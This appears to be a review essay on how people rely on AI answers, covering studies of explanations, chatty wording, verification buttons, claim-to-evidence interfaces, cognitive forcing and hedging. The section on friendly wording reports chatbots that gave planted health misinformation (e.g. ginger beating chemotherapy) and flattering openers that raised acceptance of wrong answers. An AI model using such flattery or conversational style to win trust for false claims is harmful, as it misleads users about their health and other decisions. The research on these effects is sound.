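*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* found the largest benefit from explanations, in an experiment with law school admission questions. It tested 80 university students with science and engineering backgrounds, in four groups of 20, on ten four-option logic questions. The second column below shows the share of the model's wrong answers that students replaced with the right one.

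| What students saw | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and the model's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The 20 students who were given the model's explanations gave 200 answers. If we treat those answers as independent, the margin of error is about 6 points, so the students' 12.5-point lead over the model is probably real for these ten questions.

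It is weaker evidence of how people would compare with the model in general, because the researchers picked questions so that ChatGPT would get six right and four wrong. At the rates in the table, students with explanations would beat the model only if it were right less than about 81% of the time. If it were right 95% of the time, they would score about 87% and would do better to accept every answer.

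The figures also don't show exactly how well students told right from wrong, because a student who rejected a wrong answer and then picked another wrong one wasn't counted as correcting it. With explanations, students accepted at most 52.5% of the wrong answers, so the gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was at least 37 points. Without explanations, they could have accepted up to 72.5% of the wrong answers, so the table doesn't show how much the gap widened.

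The explanations may have worked because the questions contained everything students needed to check the reasoning. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five earlier experiments with 731 people, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. Comparing a short comment on a logic problem with the text is easier than solving it.

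The same researchers also tested visual puzzles, in which people find the missing picture in a pattern. Everything needed to check the answer is on the screen here too, but students who saw the model's explanations corrected only 16.2% of its wrong answers and were no more accurate than students who saw just the answer. So being able to check the reasoning can't fully explain the results. The researchers suggest that people find it hard to translate a verbal explanation into a picture.

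The two sets of explanations also covered different things. For the puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was prompted to explain the choice it considered best. For the exam questions, ChatGPT was prompted to write one or two sentences about each of the four options. Someone who reads a comment on every option can notice a weak reason for rejecting one of them. This is more like hearing several sides of a case than reading an ordinary explanation, which supports only the answer given. Claude also had trouble counting the shapes in some puzzles, so its explanations may simply have been worse.

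### Friendly wording and a button for checking

Some changes to an answer make it more believable without making it more informative. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 people ask an AI health assistant a question, and it always replied with misinformation, such as that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. According to Digital Trends' *AI chatbots can mislead you*, one version of the assistant remembered details, made small talk and typed its replies gradually, while the other gave instant, impersonal replies. People trusted the false information more when it came from the conversational version.

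Yazan and colleagues' experiment included right answers as well as wrong ones, so it can show whether friendliness affects how well people tell them apart or only how readily they agree. Half the participants got a chatbot that used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" The odds that they agreed with a wrong answer were about 2.1 times as high as with the neutral chatbot. For right answers, the odds were about 1.9 times as high, although this increase just missed statistical significance. The two estimates are almost the same, so the friendly style seems to have made people more willing to accept any answer, although Yazan and colleagues stress the increase for wrong answers.

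Liao and Sundar also varied how participants could check the assistant's claims. One group had no way to check, and another saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. A third group could click a button to see whether evidence supported the claim, and a fourth had to click such a button before continuing. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), the university's account of the study, reports that trust fell only among people who clicked. About half of those who had a choice clicked.

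People who chose to check may have been more suspicious to begin with. The required button avoids that problem because everyone in that group had to click. A larger problem is that every reply was false, so the results can't show whether clicking helped people spot errors or made them doubt whatever they had just read. A button that leads to sound evidence should help with both right and wrong answers, as Kim and colleagues' sources did, but this experiment can't confirm that.

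### Linking each claim to its evidence

A link to a long document leaves the reader to find the relevant passage. An interface can instead split an answer into separate claims and show the evidence for each. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this for questions about scientific papers. The system matches each claim in the model's answer to claims and evidence in the papers, marks unsupported claims and lists relevant points the answer left out.

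They tested the new interface on 26 researchers and engineers at NASA. Each edited two drafts of about 300 words that a language model had written about plans for exploring Mars, one with the new interface and one with an ordinary interface that showed the cited passage when they clicked on a source. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the model was 3.68 with the new interface and 4.22 with the ordinary one. But participants left about the same share of the model's text unchanged, 75% with the new interface and 73% with the ordinary one. They also found the new interface harder to use.

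Martin-Boyle and colleagues describe this as a gap between trust and behaviour, and think people kept the model's text to avoid a tiring task. Participants were unpaid and had about 20 minutes for each draft. The measure of reliance is also a poor test of judgement, because it counts changed words regardless of their meaning. Someone who found and corrected the one false number in a draft would seem to have relied on the model almost completely.

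The experiment therefore doesn't show whether linking claims to evidence helps people find errors, but it does suggest that experts don't automatically act on their doubts. The interface may also have missed some problems, because its software doesn't find every claim. In one test, the software found 88% of the claims that people had marked in scientific texts.

Lay readers would also have to judge whether a passage supports a claim. In *Show me the evidence*, some participants were more inclined to trust passages that contained statistics, although they didn't know where the passages came from.

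### Answering first and slowing down

Another approach, called *cognitive forcing*, makes people think before they can accept an answer. An interface can hide the AI's answer until the reader has given their own, or make the reader wait. According to *AI Watchdog*, cognitive forcing has reduced people's acceptance of wrong AI advice more reliably than explanations have, at least in tasks with a single decision.

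Results vary with the setting, though. *AI Watchdog* also describes an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who probably need the help most. *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions other work in which forcing made people defer to AI even more.

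*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often find the most effective kinds of cognitive forcing frustrating or cumbersome. They are unlikely to choose a chatbot that makes them guess before every answer when another one replies immediately.

Another drawback is that readers need more time. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people wrote essays with access to a language model at different stages. Those who started without the model developed more arguments of their own when they had enough time. When time was short, they added an average of only 0.68 arguments after getting access to the model, possibly because access came too late to be useful. The study measured how well people came up with arguments, not how well they judged a model's answers, but a reader in a hurry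 would face the same problem.

A third drawback is that people who have committed to an answer may hold on to it when the AI is right. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports this in a smaller experiment, in which 27 students solved visual puzzles. They gave their own answer, then saw the AI's answer and then an explanation, and could change their answer after seeing each. Their accuracy was 37.0% at first, 49.8% after the AI's answer and 48.8% after the explanation. The explanation raised their confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 but did not improve their accuracy.

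The researchers examined 206 cases in which the student's first answer differed from the AI's. When the AI was right, students switched to its answer only 65% of the time before seeing the explanation. The more confident they were in their first answer, the less often they switched. The study had no group that saw the AI's answer from the start, so the researchers could not tell how many of these rejections came from having to answer first.

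Whether readers should answer a question themselves first depends on how often the model is right and how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time, and answering first lowers the share of its wrong answers that readers accept by 20 percentage points. If rejecting a right answer is as bad as accepting a wrong one, answering first does more harm than good when it also lowers the share of right answers they accept by more than 2.2 points. If accepting a wrong answer is nine times as bad, the limit is 20 points. Making people answer first could therefore be sensible for a few serious decisions but harmful as a general rule.

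A reader who knows nothing about the subject also gains little from guessing first. Even people who feel sure of their answer may abandon it. Jones and colleagues' participants gave up right answers they had been confident in after talking to an assistant.

It may be more promising to slow readers down with a specific question about the argument. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which people got better at recognising an AI's flawed claims when questions prompted them to reason about its claims. Unlike a delay, such a question can direct attention to the step that matters. Hiding part of the AI's work seems less useful. *AI Watchdog* describes research in which people accepted fewer wrong answers with partial solutions than with no explanation, but complete solutions worked better still.

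### Changes that only require reading

Hedges, arguments on both sides and rewritten justifications don't require readers to click or wait. *Is That Clear?* reports that people rely less on an answer when the model expresses uncertainty in the first person. If the model hedges on everything, this only makes readers more reluctant to rely on any answer. Hedges help readers tell right answers from wrong ones only if they match the model's chance of being wrong, as in Steyvers and colleagues' simulation.

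People pay attention to stated certainty even when it doesn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Show me the evidence*, participants used 62.6% of the verdicts with high certainty scores and 46.5% of those with low ones. The researchers had paired high and low scores equally often with right and wrong verdicts, so relying on the scores couldn't improve anyone's judgement. For the exam questions, ChatGPT often gave very high probabilities to its wrong answers, and students who saw the probabilities were no more accurate than students who saw only its answers. Sources have an advantage over stated certainty because they can reveal a mistake that the model presents as completely certain.

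Arguments for and against an answer don't depend on the model's confidence either, but the evidence that they help is weaker than it is for sources. The arguments widened the gap in Palod and colleagues' small experiment, but the increase could be due to chance. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found no evidence that people gave more weight to the correct answer after reading a model's arguments for both possible answers.

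Rewriting a justification to mark doubtful claims could help the many readers who never open a source, because they can see the result of the check in the text. Zhu and colleagues showed that this works to some extent for AI raters. The NASA researchers who saw similar marks next to unsupported claims became less trusting but did not edit more, so people may need clearer guidance on what to do about a marked claim.

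False alarms will also matter more as models improve. Suppose a checker marks a claim in 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If the model is right 70% of the time, 72% of the marked answers are wrong. If it is right 95% of the time, only 24% are. Readers who rejected every marked answer would then reject about three right answers for every wrong one. Others might notice that most alarms were false and start to ignore them. *Who Does What?* mentions this kind of "alert fatigue" among doctors. A mark would still be useful if it led readers to look at a source, because a false alarm would then take a minute of their time instead of making them reject a right answer.
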